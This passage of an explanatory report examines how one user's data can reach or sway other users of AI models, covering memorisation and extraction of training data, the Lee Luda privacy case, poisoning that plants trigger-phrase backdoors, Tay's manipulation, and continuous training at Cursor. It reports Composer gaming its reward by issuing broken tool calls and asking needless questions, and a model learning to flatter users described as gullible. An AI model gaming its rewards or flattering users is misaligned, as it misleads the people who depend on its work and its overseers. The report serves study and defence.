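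A more thorough approach is to train on synthetic conversations instead of the originals. *Orchestration-Free Customer Service Automation* (2026) compared a small Llama model trained on 1,000 raw customer dialogues with one trained on synthetic dialogues that kept the business procedure but dropped the customers' details. The model trained on raw dialogues often reproduced customers' preferences, such as price range and type of food, and the other model did so less. The models chose among candidate answers, which is weaker evidence of leakage than if they had produced the preferences unprompted. Differential privacy is another option. In *Unintended Memorization*, it sometimes reduced leakage more than other methods did, but it was unstable and tended to make the model less useful.

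### What researchers have recovered

In the latest measurements, models reproduced only short stretches of most training text. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) tested models trained on a large collection of Portuguese web pages. In over 99% of samples, the longest match with the original was six words or fewer.

Short matches may not be memorisation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia passages from the training data of a model, OLMo 2 32B, with similar passages written after its training ended. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens of 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later passages, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation came from the text being predictable. For 50 tokens, the rate on training passages fell to 0.74%. Only one of the 5,000 later passages matched, and it contained text from the training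 data.

Cooper and colleagues also tested individual books on Llama 3.1 70B, using a newer book by the same author as the comparison. They found evidence that the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, and almost none that it had memorised a thriller called *Killer Instinct*. Memorised text is often impractical to recover, however. If a passage has probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

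1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For some passages that counted as memorised, p was so small that the model would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of reproducing them. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that the model would reproduce word for word fell to 12.3%.

Despite safeguards that these open models lack, four commercial chatbots reproduced long passages of books in tests by Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), reported in *Extracting books from production language models*. Most of the attempts yielded 10% of a book or less. Published books tend to appear online in many copies and extracts, so these results are a poor guide to whether a conversation that one person had once could be recovered.

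Conversations would probably enter training at a later stage than books, but models can memorise text from later stages too. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, found that open models reproduced examples from fine-tuning. More surprisingly, a model also reproduced questions from reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and does not directly train the model to repeat the question. Examples that resembled others in the data seemed more likely to be reproduced. Many outputs kept the substance of an example but changed details such as the numbers, and the researchers estimate that ordinary text matching misses at least nine-tenths of the training data their models reproduced. Their looser measure, which allows for such changes, could also count coincidences, since a model can produce a mathematics exercise similar to one it was never trained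 on. Their method does not directly apply to closed models such as ChatGPT.

According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), earlier studies estimated that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences in their training data. Ana could learn little from any single rate, because a model can memorise most of one book and almost nothing of another.

### Lee Luda

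Private messages reached strangers in South Korea, mostly by a simpler route than memorisation. The startup Scatter Lab ran Science of Love, an app whose users uploaded their KakaoTalk chats and paid for an estimate of how much the other person liked them. In December 2020 the company launched Lee Luda (also spelled Iruda), a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It attracted more than 750,000 users in under a month.

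Users of Scatter Lab's chatbot Irooda soon reported that it was giving out real names and detailed addresses. Bu wrote in *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations* that some users had typed the pet name a former partner used for them and received replies in a similar tone. Scatter Lab responded that it had removed names, phone numbers and addresses from the data. Bu reported in *Irooda Personal Information Leak* that the company had suspended the service by 12 January 2021.

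South Korea's privacy regulator, however, found that Scatter Lab had trained the chatbot on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people without deleting or encrypting their names, phone numbers or addresses, according to *South Korea*, the Future of Privacy Forum's summary of the ruling. The company had also put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database, from which the chatbot selected its replies. A stranger could therefore receive a sentence that a woman had sent to someone she knew, even if the model's weights had memorised nothing.

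This makes the users' reports credible, though the regulator's findings concern how the company handled the data and don't confirm each reported leak. It also limits what can be learned from the case about newer chatbots, which normally generate replies token by token. The closest modern equivalent would be an assistant that searches other people's stored conversations.

The company had relied on a line about "new service development" in its apps' terms, but the regulator ruled that users could not have foreseen a chatbot from that. The Korea Times (2021) pointed out that the other people in the uploaded chats had not been asked for consent. In April 2021 the regulator imposed penalties of 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations. Jo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* that these included keeping the data of people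 who had left the apps. Scatter Lab had also published 1,431 messages containing 22 first names and 34 locations on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Users also sued. In June 2025 a Seoul court awarded them up to 400,000 won each and rejected Scatter Lab's argument that it had disguised the data enough, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. The company appealed.

### Fears about company secrets

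Companies also fear that a chatbot will learn secrets from what employees paste into it and repeat them to a competitor. The public evidence that this has happened is weak. For example, if a chatbot writes code very like a company's own, the model may have learned from similar public code, or the problem may have one obvious solution.

To prove a leak, the company would have to show that its text was in the training data for that checkpoint. Outsiders can rarely do this, because the leading laboratories don't publish their training data. If an employee pasted the code only after the deployer had collected the data, the weights cannot contain it. The company would also have to show, using the comparison that Cooper and colleagues made, that the model produces this code far more readily than similar code that was not in its training data.

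Companies have reason to take precautions against a model revealing their secrets to competitors, because employees use personal accounts for work and models can memorise training text. But a secret that one employee pasted once is harder to extract than text from famous books, which was repeated many times in the training data, and a competitor would need to know roughly what to ask for.

### How few documents can plant a behaviour

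A malicious user might want to put something into the training data instead of getting something out. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed that the number of documents needed for this can stay about the same as models and their training data grow. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would be a vast amount of text for a large model. The team trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models'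 training data.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data when the researchers fine-tuned a finished model. That fits Hillel and colleagues' experiment with ratings, in which adding ordinary examples weakened the attack only modestly.

The figure of 250 does not apply to every attack, though. *SilentCall* (2026) tried to plant a more complex behaviour, a hidden use of a software tool, in 161 training runs of a model with 4 billion parameters. The behaviour never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, and it became common only at about 1,000. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a model's initial training data, about 600 times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest models. After later training, the planted behaviour appeared at least once in 32 attempts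 in 20% to 24% of tests.

It is also unclear whether a constant number of poisoned documents would suffice for much larger models. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poison changes with its size and how far it has been trained. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Souly and colleagues' models were much smaller than the leading models, and that making a model produce gibberish is very different from making it reveal private data.

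One determined person could hold 250 conversations with a chatbot, so the result is relevant to chat logs. But Souly and colleagues wrote every word of their poisoned documents and put all of them into training, whereas a chatbot's user writes only part of each conversation and the deployer decides which conversations to use. If the deployer trained on one conversation in a thousand, chosen at random, an attacker would need to hold about 250,000 conversations to get 250 into the training data. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, further training on clean text also gradually weakened a planted behaviour.

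A behaviour tied to a trigger phrase would affect Ben only if the phrase appeared in his context. This protects most users but makes the behaviour hard to find in testing. Adding clean data is a weak defence, so a deployer would do better to cap each user's contribution, as with ratings. The cap works only if the deployer can tell which accounts belong to the same person.

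## Models updated continuously from live use

Most AI companies release a new model only every few months, so Ana's reactions take at least that long to affect Ben. *Online learning* can cut the delay to hours. The service records how people respond to the model, turns their responses into a reward signal, uses it to update the weights and deploys the new checkpoint. People's responses to that checkpoint then feed the next update.

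A short cycle leaves little time for review. Expert testers who tried the April 2025 update to GPT-4o before its release told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off. But no company could have such testers try several checkpoints a day, so most of the checking has to be automatic. The advantage of a short cycle is that when a fault shows up in users' reactions, the company can start to correct it in the next checkpoint, the same day.

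### Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016 and shut it down the next day, after it had praised Hitler and called for feminists to die. People still cite Tay as the classic case of users corrupting an AI. Microsoft's own publicity supports that reading, since Microsoft promised on its website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (NPR, 2016).

Much of what Tay wrote did not require learning. If a user told it to "repeat after me", it would repeat whatever came next, and CNN (2016) identified this as the weakness that hostile users exploited. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) looked through Tay's 96,000-plus tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of users' words.

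Tay made other remarks unprompted. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* concluded that Tay had absorbed hate speech as it learned. PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records that attackers skewed Tay's dataset. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*, however, called it unclear how much Tay had learned.

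Quartz's caution fits the evidence better. The best evidence that Tay learned from its users is Microsoft's statement to the press that "as it learns", some of its responses reflected the interactions people were having with it. But Microsoft declined to tell NPR how the algorithm worked, and in its apology, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, it blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability it didn't name. The Gervais remark could have come from the public data that Microsoft used to build Tay. Within 15 hours Tay also called feminism a cult and declared that it loved feminism, which doesn't look like steady training in one direction. Nobody has published the comparison needed to show that one user's abuse changed another user's replies, which would require asking Tay the same question before and after the abuse, from an account that took no part in it.

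### BlenderBot 3

Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. Days later, Bloomberg News' *Meta’s AI Chatbot Repeats Election and Anti-Semitic Conspiracies* (2022) reported that it was claiming Donald Trump had won the 2020 election. The article mentioned Tay and described chatbots as software that learns from the public. Meta had itself said in its launch post (Meta AI, 2022) that the model learned more as more people interacted with it.

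Meta had not yet updated the model's weights with data from those people. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains in a footnote to the word "continually" in its subtitle that training happens in large batches and that "the model is not updated online". In its warning to users, which Fortune (2022) quoted, Meta also said that feedback would improve future chatbots. The offensive claims more likely came from the original model's training text (which included Reddit discussions), from web pages that the chatbot searched, or from what the user had just typed.

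Ten months later, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) described BlenderBot 3x, a successor that Meta trained on the public's conversations and feedback. About 30% of participants had tried to provoke the chatbot or sent it toxic messages. The feedback was also unreliable. Paid reviewers judged that 46% of the replies users had flagged as inappropriate were good. They approved 90% of the replies that users liked, but also 82.5% of those that got no feedback.

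Meta therefore trained a reward model on both the reviewers' judgements and the users' feedback, and used it to make good replies more likely and bad ones less likely. Reviewers rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. This is a well-documented case of some users improving a model for others, but the process relied on paid reviewers and took most of a year.

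Shuster and colleagues also summarise Meta's tests of how much damage hostile users could do if nobody filtered them out, which used a benchmark designed for this purpose. When half the users were trolls, ordinary training produced an error rate of 31%. Removing suspicious examples one at a time cut it to 19%. Also taking into account each user's whole record cut it to 12%, not far from the 8% that the researchers achieved when they knew who all the trolls were and removed them. The record helps because a troll's individual messages may look harmless, but the pattern across many of them is recognisable. When all the users were helpful, the combined filter raised the error rate only slightly, from 4% to 5%.

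### Cursor Tab

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has published an unusually detailed account of online learning in a commercial product. It started with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next change to the code. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, the model handles over 400 million requests a day, so the company collects a vast number of these choices without asking programmers for ratings.

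Jackson and colleagues illustrate the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, its expected reward is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. A model that maximises this reward will make a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is better than one in four and otherwise stay silent. The real reward also takes account of the length of the suggestion and of jumps to other places in the code.

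To raise the average reward J, Cursor uses a policy gradient, a method that estimates which change to the weights θ would increase J fastest:

∇J(θ) = E [ R(s, a) ∇ log π_θ(a | s) ]

Here s is the state of the programmer's code, a is what the model does, R is the reward and π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the model does a in state s. Each example changes the weights to make a rewarded action more likely or a penalised one less likely, in proportion to the reward. The estimate is valid only for actions taken by the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to spend 1.5 to 2 hours giving users the new checkpoint and collecting their reactions before it can make another update.

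The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same amount of work (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all of the benefit came from fewer unwanted interruptions.

### A new Composer every five hours

Composer, Cursor's larger model, is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code on request. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes its main training as further pretraining followed by large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company added live users in 2026 because programmers are much harder to simulate than their computers, which a simulation can reproduce quite faithfully.

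Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current checkpoint. Software in the editor records what users do next, and Cursor distils these records into rewards. Most tasks are short enough that users react within an hour of the suggested edit. The company then uses these rewards to adjust all of the model's weights. Next it runs the new checkpoint through automated evaluations, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions. If the results are good, it deploys the checkpoint. The process takes about five hours, so the version of Composer a programmer uses can change during a working day.

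Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by comparing versions on live users. With the updated model, code edits were 2.28% more likely to persist in the user's project, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. The company gives no sample sizes or margins of error. Counting dissatisfied messages has the same weakness as the trial that misled OpenAI, because a model trained to please users may score well without being more useful. The persistence of edits is better evidence, because users have little reason to keep code that fails, even if they like the model's messages.

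Composer also learned to exploit two flaws in its reward. First, Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made a broken tool call, an invalid request to read a file or run a command. On a task that the model was likely to fail, a genuine attempt usually received a penalty, while a broken call received neither a reward nor a penalty. Training made genuine attempts less likely, which made broken calls more likely because the probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to one. Cursor stopped this by counting broken calls as failures.

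The other flaw let Composer avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of writing risky code, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, but it is designed to make a suggestion worthwhile once its chance of acceptance passes 25%. A quirk in Composer's reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses containing edits began to drop steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

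Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks hard to sustain, so that each one "essentially becomes a bug report". The needless questions don't quite fit, since the company's monitoring exposed them. Faults like this are easy to see in aggregate data, but almost impossible for an individual user to notice. A programmer who gets one reasonable-sounding question can't tell that everyone else is getting more questions too.

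### How much one user can change

In each cycle, the change to Composer's weights depends roughly on an average over the examples in the batch:

update ∝ (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

where gᵢ is the push from example i and N is the number of examples. Suppose that a cycle collects 5 billion tokens and that Ana, who has had a busy afternoon, accounts for 5 million of them. If pushes are similar in size, she contributes about 0.1% of the update. Jackson and colleagues say they need large batches because the reactions are noisy. The limit on any one person's influence is a by-product.

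That limit is weaker over many cycles. Random pushes partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of updates, while the total of pushes in the same direction grows in proportion to the number of updates. After 100 updates, or about three weeks at one every five hours, the random total is about ten times as large as after one update and the steady total is 100 times as large. Ana's odd choices on one afternoon will be lost among the random variation, but somebody who rewarded the same habit every day might eventually have an effect. As with ratings, rare subjects, such as a little-used programming language, would be the most exposed.

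If many users share a bias, the model learns it, just as it does when a deployer averages ratings. Suppose that most programmers keep code that runs, without noticing that it has a security weakness. Because they keep the edits, the model is rewarded for them, and each update makes it slightly more likely to write such code for everyone. Cursor has not reported this problem, but it is plausible, since Hillel and colleagues readily steered a model towards insecure code with malicious ratings.

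Nobody appears to have publicly reported deliberate manipulation of a continuously updated commercial model like Composer. Tay is the closest candidate, but nobody has shown that its users changed what it had learned. Jackson and colleagues mention no attacks on Composer, and no limit on how much a single account can contribute. Because the model writes the code, an attacker could only reward things the model already does sometimes, and would probably need many accounts to outweigh ordinary users. But accepting bad suggestions looks much like normal use, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

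The risk of disclosure is probably smaller than when a deployer trains on the text of conversations, but Barbero and colleagues' results with reinforcement learning suggest it isn't zero.

Other companies may be starting to do the same. AIgazine, a news site, reported that in early 2026 xAI ran Grok 4.20 through a weekly cycle of collecting users' feedback, learning from it and testing the result before release. It is unclear from the report whether this changed the model's weights or only the instructions and software around it.

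### Research on learning from deployment

Few researchers have access to live traffic on Cursor's scale. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a reproduction of the Tab method that used another AI model instead of users to judge suggestions. A coding model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, surpassing a related model with 32 billion. But these scores also came from an AI judge, so they show that the model learned to produce suggestions that an AI judge rates highly, and are weaker evidence that programmers would have liked them.

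Much of the work in 2026 trains models on more than whether the user accepted the result. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the message a user sends after a reply. If Ana answers "shorter, please", the model can usually write a better reply once it has read her complaint. The method compares the model's original behaviour with how it would have behaved with the complaint in its context, and trains the weights towards the second version. The next user then gets the improvement without having to complain. Training on real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, improved the model's scores for alignment and following instructions without degrading its other abilities.

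But Ben may have wanted the longer reply. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) addresses this problem. A single message may call for several changes that belong to different kinds of task, or may give no reliable reason for a lasting change. The proposed method is meant to limit each change to the conditions that the feedback supports. If it works well, Ana's request for a brief email would not shorten the explanations of medical results that Ben gets.

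*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a step before training, in which the system extracts general lessons from records of the model's use. It then trains the model to act as if those lessons were in its context, even when they are not. The improved model goes back into use, and the cycle repeats. In text-based games, performance rose over successive rounds, and the extracted lessons worked much better than the raw records. In a shared service, the deployer could also inspect the lessons before training and remove any that were false or contained private details. But the games had clear rules and no hostile users, so the results do not show how well the method would work where rules are unclear or users are hostile.

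Google's Titans design would shorten the cycle even further. According to Transformer, a small memory module updates its own weights whenever the model receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. If a deployer kept one shared copy of the module, Ana's updates could reach Ben almost at once. Keeping a separate copy for each user would prevent this.

The longest test of repeated updates suggests that small errors in reading people's reactions can do serious damage. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, had small language models carry out 30 tasks a day for a simulated user and trained them each night on the attempts that seemed successful. The study included 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year. In one set of runs, a separate model used the user's reactions to classify which attempts had succeeded. It misclassified polite remarks as approval when users were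 giving up, and three of the five models collapsed after the first night's training.

An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of the five models trained with it stayed close to those trained on the true outcomes for two weeks. It still failed in a customer-service test where users could not see whether the model had done what they asked. The judge classified their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected were failures for which the customer had thanked the model. Across 97 two-week runs, models trained on a higher share of failures tended to perform worse at the end (correlation −0.81).

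Each of Kongsilp's models served one simulated user, so the experiments did not measure influence between people. A shared service would have many more examples, which would reduce errors from random misreadings, but politeness is common enough that its effect would not average out. Careful selection left the models with the improved judge few examples to learn from. Those examples stayed mostly correct, but by day 60 the models' performance had fallen to the level of models that judged their own work, a decline that a two-week trial would have missed.

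## Personalisation that draws on other users

Deployers use *personalisation* to change the model for one user, rather than for everyone at once as continuous updates do, so that Ana and Ben get different answers to the same question. A service can put a private profile of Ben in his context, train a small set of extra weights for him, or fill gaps in his profile with the records of people who resemble him. Only the third method deliberately adds other people's data to his profile, but other people's behaviour can affect his answers in all three cases.

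### Private profiles

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among the products with persistent memory. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024, mostly as a list of facts that users asked it to save. OpenAI's announcement of a 2026 upgrade, *Dreaming*, describes a background process that reads across a user's past chats, writes up what seems useful and revises it over time. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that the user went.

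None of this requires another user's data. The sources listed in OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* are the user's own chats, saved memories, instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. But an inbox contains other people's messages, so if Ana has connected hers, anyone who emails her could in principle affect her answers.

The shared weights are a more important route, because they determine what the model does with Ana's profile. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, the model learned to flatter users whose notes described them as gullible, and keeping each person's notes private would not have prevented this. Ana's profile can also affect other people, because OpenAI may train future models on remembered information from personal accounts if their owners allow it.

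A profile may also change a user's experience less than expected. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a trial at Google DeepMind, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. The chatbot received either summaries of the person's earlier sessions, a summary of a long questionnaire, or no personal information. Repeated use affected how competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, more than personalisation did. But the profiles did affect what people disclosed and how receptive they were to advice.

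A system also has to match each private profile to the right person. In *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization*, Lum and Zhang (2026) built a memory system for several cooperating agents and found that the agents had no consistent way to identify the user. When the software used the agent's identifier instead, it mixed up different users' data in trials that ran at the same time. They fixed this by making one central layer identify the user for every request.

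### Extra weights for one user

A deployer can store what it learns about Ben in extra weights called an *adapter*. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) writes the output of an adapted part of the network as

h = W₀x + BAx

where x is the list of numbers entering that part, W₀ is the frozen matrix of shared weights, and B and A are thin matrices fitted to Ben's history. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a typical rank of 8, B and A together hold 65,536. A service can therefore afford to store one adapter per person while everyone shares the base model, as *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) points out.

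If the deployer trains B and A only on Ben's records and uses them only for his requests, other users can affect the model he gets only through W₀. The standard method, according to *PLUME* (2026), first trains one common adapter on all users' pooled training data and merges it into the base model. It then trains a separate adapter for each user, so Ben's adapter starts from a model that everyone in the pool has influenced.

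The common adapter can account for most of the improvement. In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026), a small Gemma model scored 23.1 on average with no adapter, 33.1 with one adapter for everybody and 33.3 after further training for each user. It scored highest, at 34.1, with a hypernetwork, a single network shared by all users that generates their adapters. Across four set-ups, separately trained adapters beat the common one for 56% to 60% of users, while generated adapters did so for 70% to 87%.

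Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, looked for directions of change that adapters trained separately for different people had in common. They found that 32 directions learned from one group of users captured 54% to 68% of the changes in other users' adapters, measured by squared size, while random directions captured 0.8%. Part of the overlap came from the task, since directions learned from randomly divided data also captured a substantial share, though 14 to 21 percentage points less.

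Two users' adapters can be similar even if neither user influenced the other. But Sui and colleagues then built LINEUP, a system in which a new user's personalisation does depend on earlier users. It learns a bank of reusable adjustments from one set of people, then uses a new user's history to select among them. The system fits only eight numbers to the new user, compared with 4.19 million for the private adapters in the same tests. LINEUP scored best on all 12 measures across six tasks. The new user's data doesn't change the bank, so influence runs only from earlier users to later ones unless the deployer retrains the bank.

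A deployer can also specialise a model for a group. Cursor plans to do this for organisations, which would let colleagues affect one another's results.

### Profiles that borrow from similar users

Private profiles and personal adapters work poorly for newcomers because they have little history. Online shops dealt with this through *collaborative filtering*, which infers one person's tastes from the behaviour of many. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) describes it as the dominant approach on platforms since the early 1990s. In an example from Communications of the ACM, Amazon tells shoppers that people who bought one item also typically bought another.

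Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Atom to Community*, brought this idea to the memory of AI agents with a system called STEAM. Suppose that Ana and Ben use a film service built on it. When Ben watches a few comedies, his agent writes a short note about that taste and links it to the films. The system converts the note into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of other users' notes:

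similarity(i, j) = (eᵢ · eⱼ) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖eⱼ‖)

Here eᵢ and eⱼ are the embeddings of two notes. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 if the notes have little in common. The system links Ben's note to its closest matches if they score at least 0.5.

Next, STEAM groups all the notes within two links of Ben's into a community and has a language model write a summary of them. If Ben's note matches Carla's and Carla's matches Ana's, Ana's note joins the community even though it was not a close match for Ben's. When Ben wants a recommendation, his agent finds his relevant note, uses it to find the community, and looks up what the other users in that community watched. Those records enter the model's context with the films it has to choose between.

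In one of Liao and colleagues' case studies, the agent had to predict whether a user would choose *Dave* or *Mother*. The user's own note led to another note in the same community, whose attached viewing record matched *Dave*, and the agent chose *Dave*. Ana could affect Ben in the same way just by watching a film. She could also affect him less directly, because one new link can merge several communities, changing whose records his agent reads.

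The measured benefit of the communities was small. The researchers sampled 100 users from each of three datasets, covering CDs, clothing and films, and had the system rank each user's real next choice among ten items. With communities, it put the right item first for 32, 28 and 17 users respectively, compared with 28, 26 and 16 without them. That difference of seven users in 300 could easily be chance, though Liao and colleagues call the loss notable. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of influence, because a stranger's record can change the recommendation from one wrong item to another.

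Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoPersona*, use similar people to help a model write as a particular user would. Their system describes each user along several dimensions, such as tone and favourite genre, and finds close matches on each. It puts summaries of those people in the prompt, sometimes with short quotations from what they wrote. It also blends numerical profiles, roughly as

blended profile = γ × own profile + (1 − γ) × average of similar users

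where γ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the amount of evidence about the user. A newcomer's profile therefore consists largely of other people, and their influence fades as the newcomer's own history grows.

The researchers tested the system on Amazon reviews. For books, adding the summaries and quotations raised a standard measure of word overlap with the user's real review from 0.382 to 0.395. Selecting the user's own most recent reviews, instead of those that best matched the request, raised the score by nearly as much again, to 0.406. Amazon reviews are already public, but in a chatbot the same method would put one person's private words in another person's context, where the model might repeat them. Memory pools that several users write to carry the same risk.

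### A model of personal and population influence

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, put personal and pooled learning on a single scale. They represent a writing style as a set of probabilities for linguistic features, and let each person and that person's model adapt to each other. In a lightly simplified notation, each step is

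pᵢ′ = (1 − α) pᵢ + α [ (1 − λ) rᵢ + λ qᵢ ]

qᵢ′ = β qᵢ + (1 − β) [ ρ pᵢ′ + (1 − ρ) P′ ]

Person i currently writes in style pᵢ, would prefer style rᵢ and uses a model that writes in style qᵢ. A prime marks the value at the next step, and P′ is the weighted average of everyone's new style. The number λ sets how far people conform to their models, while α and β set how quickly people and models change.

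The parameter ρ sets whom a model learns from. At ρ = 1 it learns only from its own user, and at ρ = 0 it learns only from the population average. If everyone has the same λ, below 1, the model's style settles at

qᵢ = ρη rᵢ + (1 − ρη) R, where η = (1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ)

and R is the weighted average of everyone's preferred style. The person's own writing settles at η rᵢ + (1 − η) R.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Ana and Ben are the only users, that they count equally and that λ is 0.5. Ben likes to end 10% of his sentences with an exclamation mark and Ana 70% of hers, so R is 40%. At ρ = 0.5, η is 2/3 and ρη is 1/3, so Ben's model settles at (1/3 × 10%) + (2/3 × 40%) = 30%. Now suppose that Ana's preferred rate falls to 40%, which lowers R to 25%, while Ben's stays the same.

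| ρ | Ben's model before Ana changes | Ben's model after | Ben's own writing before | Ben's own writing after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| 0 | 40% | 25% | 25% | 17.5% |

Ana's effect on Ben's model is proportional to (1 − ρη) times her weight in the average. If a million users were weighted equally, she would have almost no effect. A change of taste that most of them shared would still affect Ben's model, just as a shared bias remains when a deployer averages ratings.

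Thejaswi and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 100 writers over 200 steps. The final diversity of the writers' styles rose steadily with ρ, from about 0.057 at ρ = 0 to 0.171 at ρ = 1, where a diversity of 0 means that everyone writes alike. They also proved that, when everyone has the same λ, personalisation makes the differences between people 1/(1 − ρλ) times as large as with one shared model. In another analysis, which assumes particular values for clarity and distinctiveness, people conformed more than was best for the group because they ignored how much others valued the contrast.

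These results describe equations, and the researchers caution that their parameters are not estimates of real behaviour. The case of ρ = 1 is also more isolated than a private profile or a personal adapter, which sits on top of frozen weights that all users continue to share. In the equations, repeated updates eventually erase the model that everyone started with, so it doesn't appear in the final formula.

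### Evidence from recommender systems and chatbots

The closest established evidence that strangers can exploit borrowed profiles comes from recommender systems, where people have used fake accounts to promote or demote products. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024), a survey, cites research on the problem from 2004, and *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) refers to more than a decade of such work. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025), researchers have manipulated YouTube, Google Search, Amazon and Yelp in experiments, and Amazon, Sony and eBay have reported real attacks. *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that a single fake profile can be enough for an attack, though it may not be enough against a large service with good defences.

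STEAM and CoPersona rely on data from users who appear similar, which is also what makes recommenders vulnerable. The experiments on both systems measured how well they served ordinary users, so it is unknown how easily a fake user could distort their output.

There is even less public evidence about deployed chatbots. Amazon describes the memory of its shopping assistant, Rufus, as based on the customer's own activity, and said it would extend this to services such as Kindle and Prime Video. Chain Store Age reports that Amazon trained Rufus on customer reviews and community questions and answers, so other customers' words can affect its advice without entering anyone's profile. It is unclear from either account whether Rufus also uses the records of similar customers. The published tests of community-based profiles used old purchases, ratings and reviews, so it is an inference that Ana could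 change Ben's chatbot in this way. The inference is safe for any chatbot that does draw on similar users' records, because it is designed to let those records affect its answers.

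## Agent memory shared between users

When AI agents share memory across users, one user's agent can reuse what another's has learned. If Ana's agent has spent an hour finding out how the company's database stores dates, Ben's agent can read the note it left and skip that work. Both agents run on the same weights, and the note changes Ben's answer only because it is in his agent's context.

### How a note reaches another user

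A typical example is EHRAgent, a research system that answers questions about hospital records by writing database code. After it answers Ana, it saves a record of her question, the background knowledge it used and the code that produced the answer. When Ben asks a question, the software finds the four stored records whose embeddings are most similar to that of his question and copies them into the model's context as worked examples. The model then writes code for Ben, often by adapting Ana's. Other agents skip the search and give the model the whole history of a shared channel.

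Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, describe all such systems with three operations. In a simplified notation, they are

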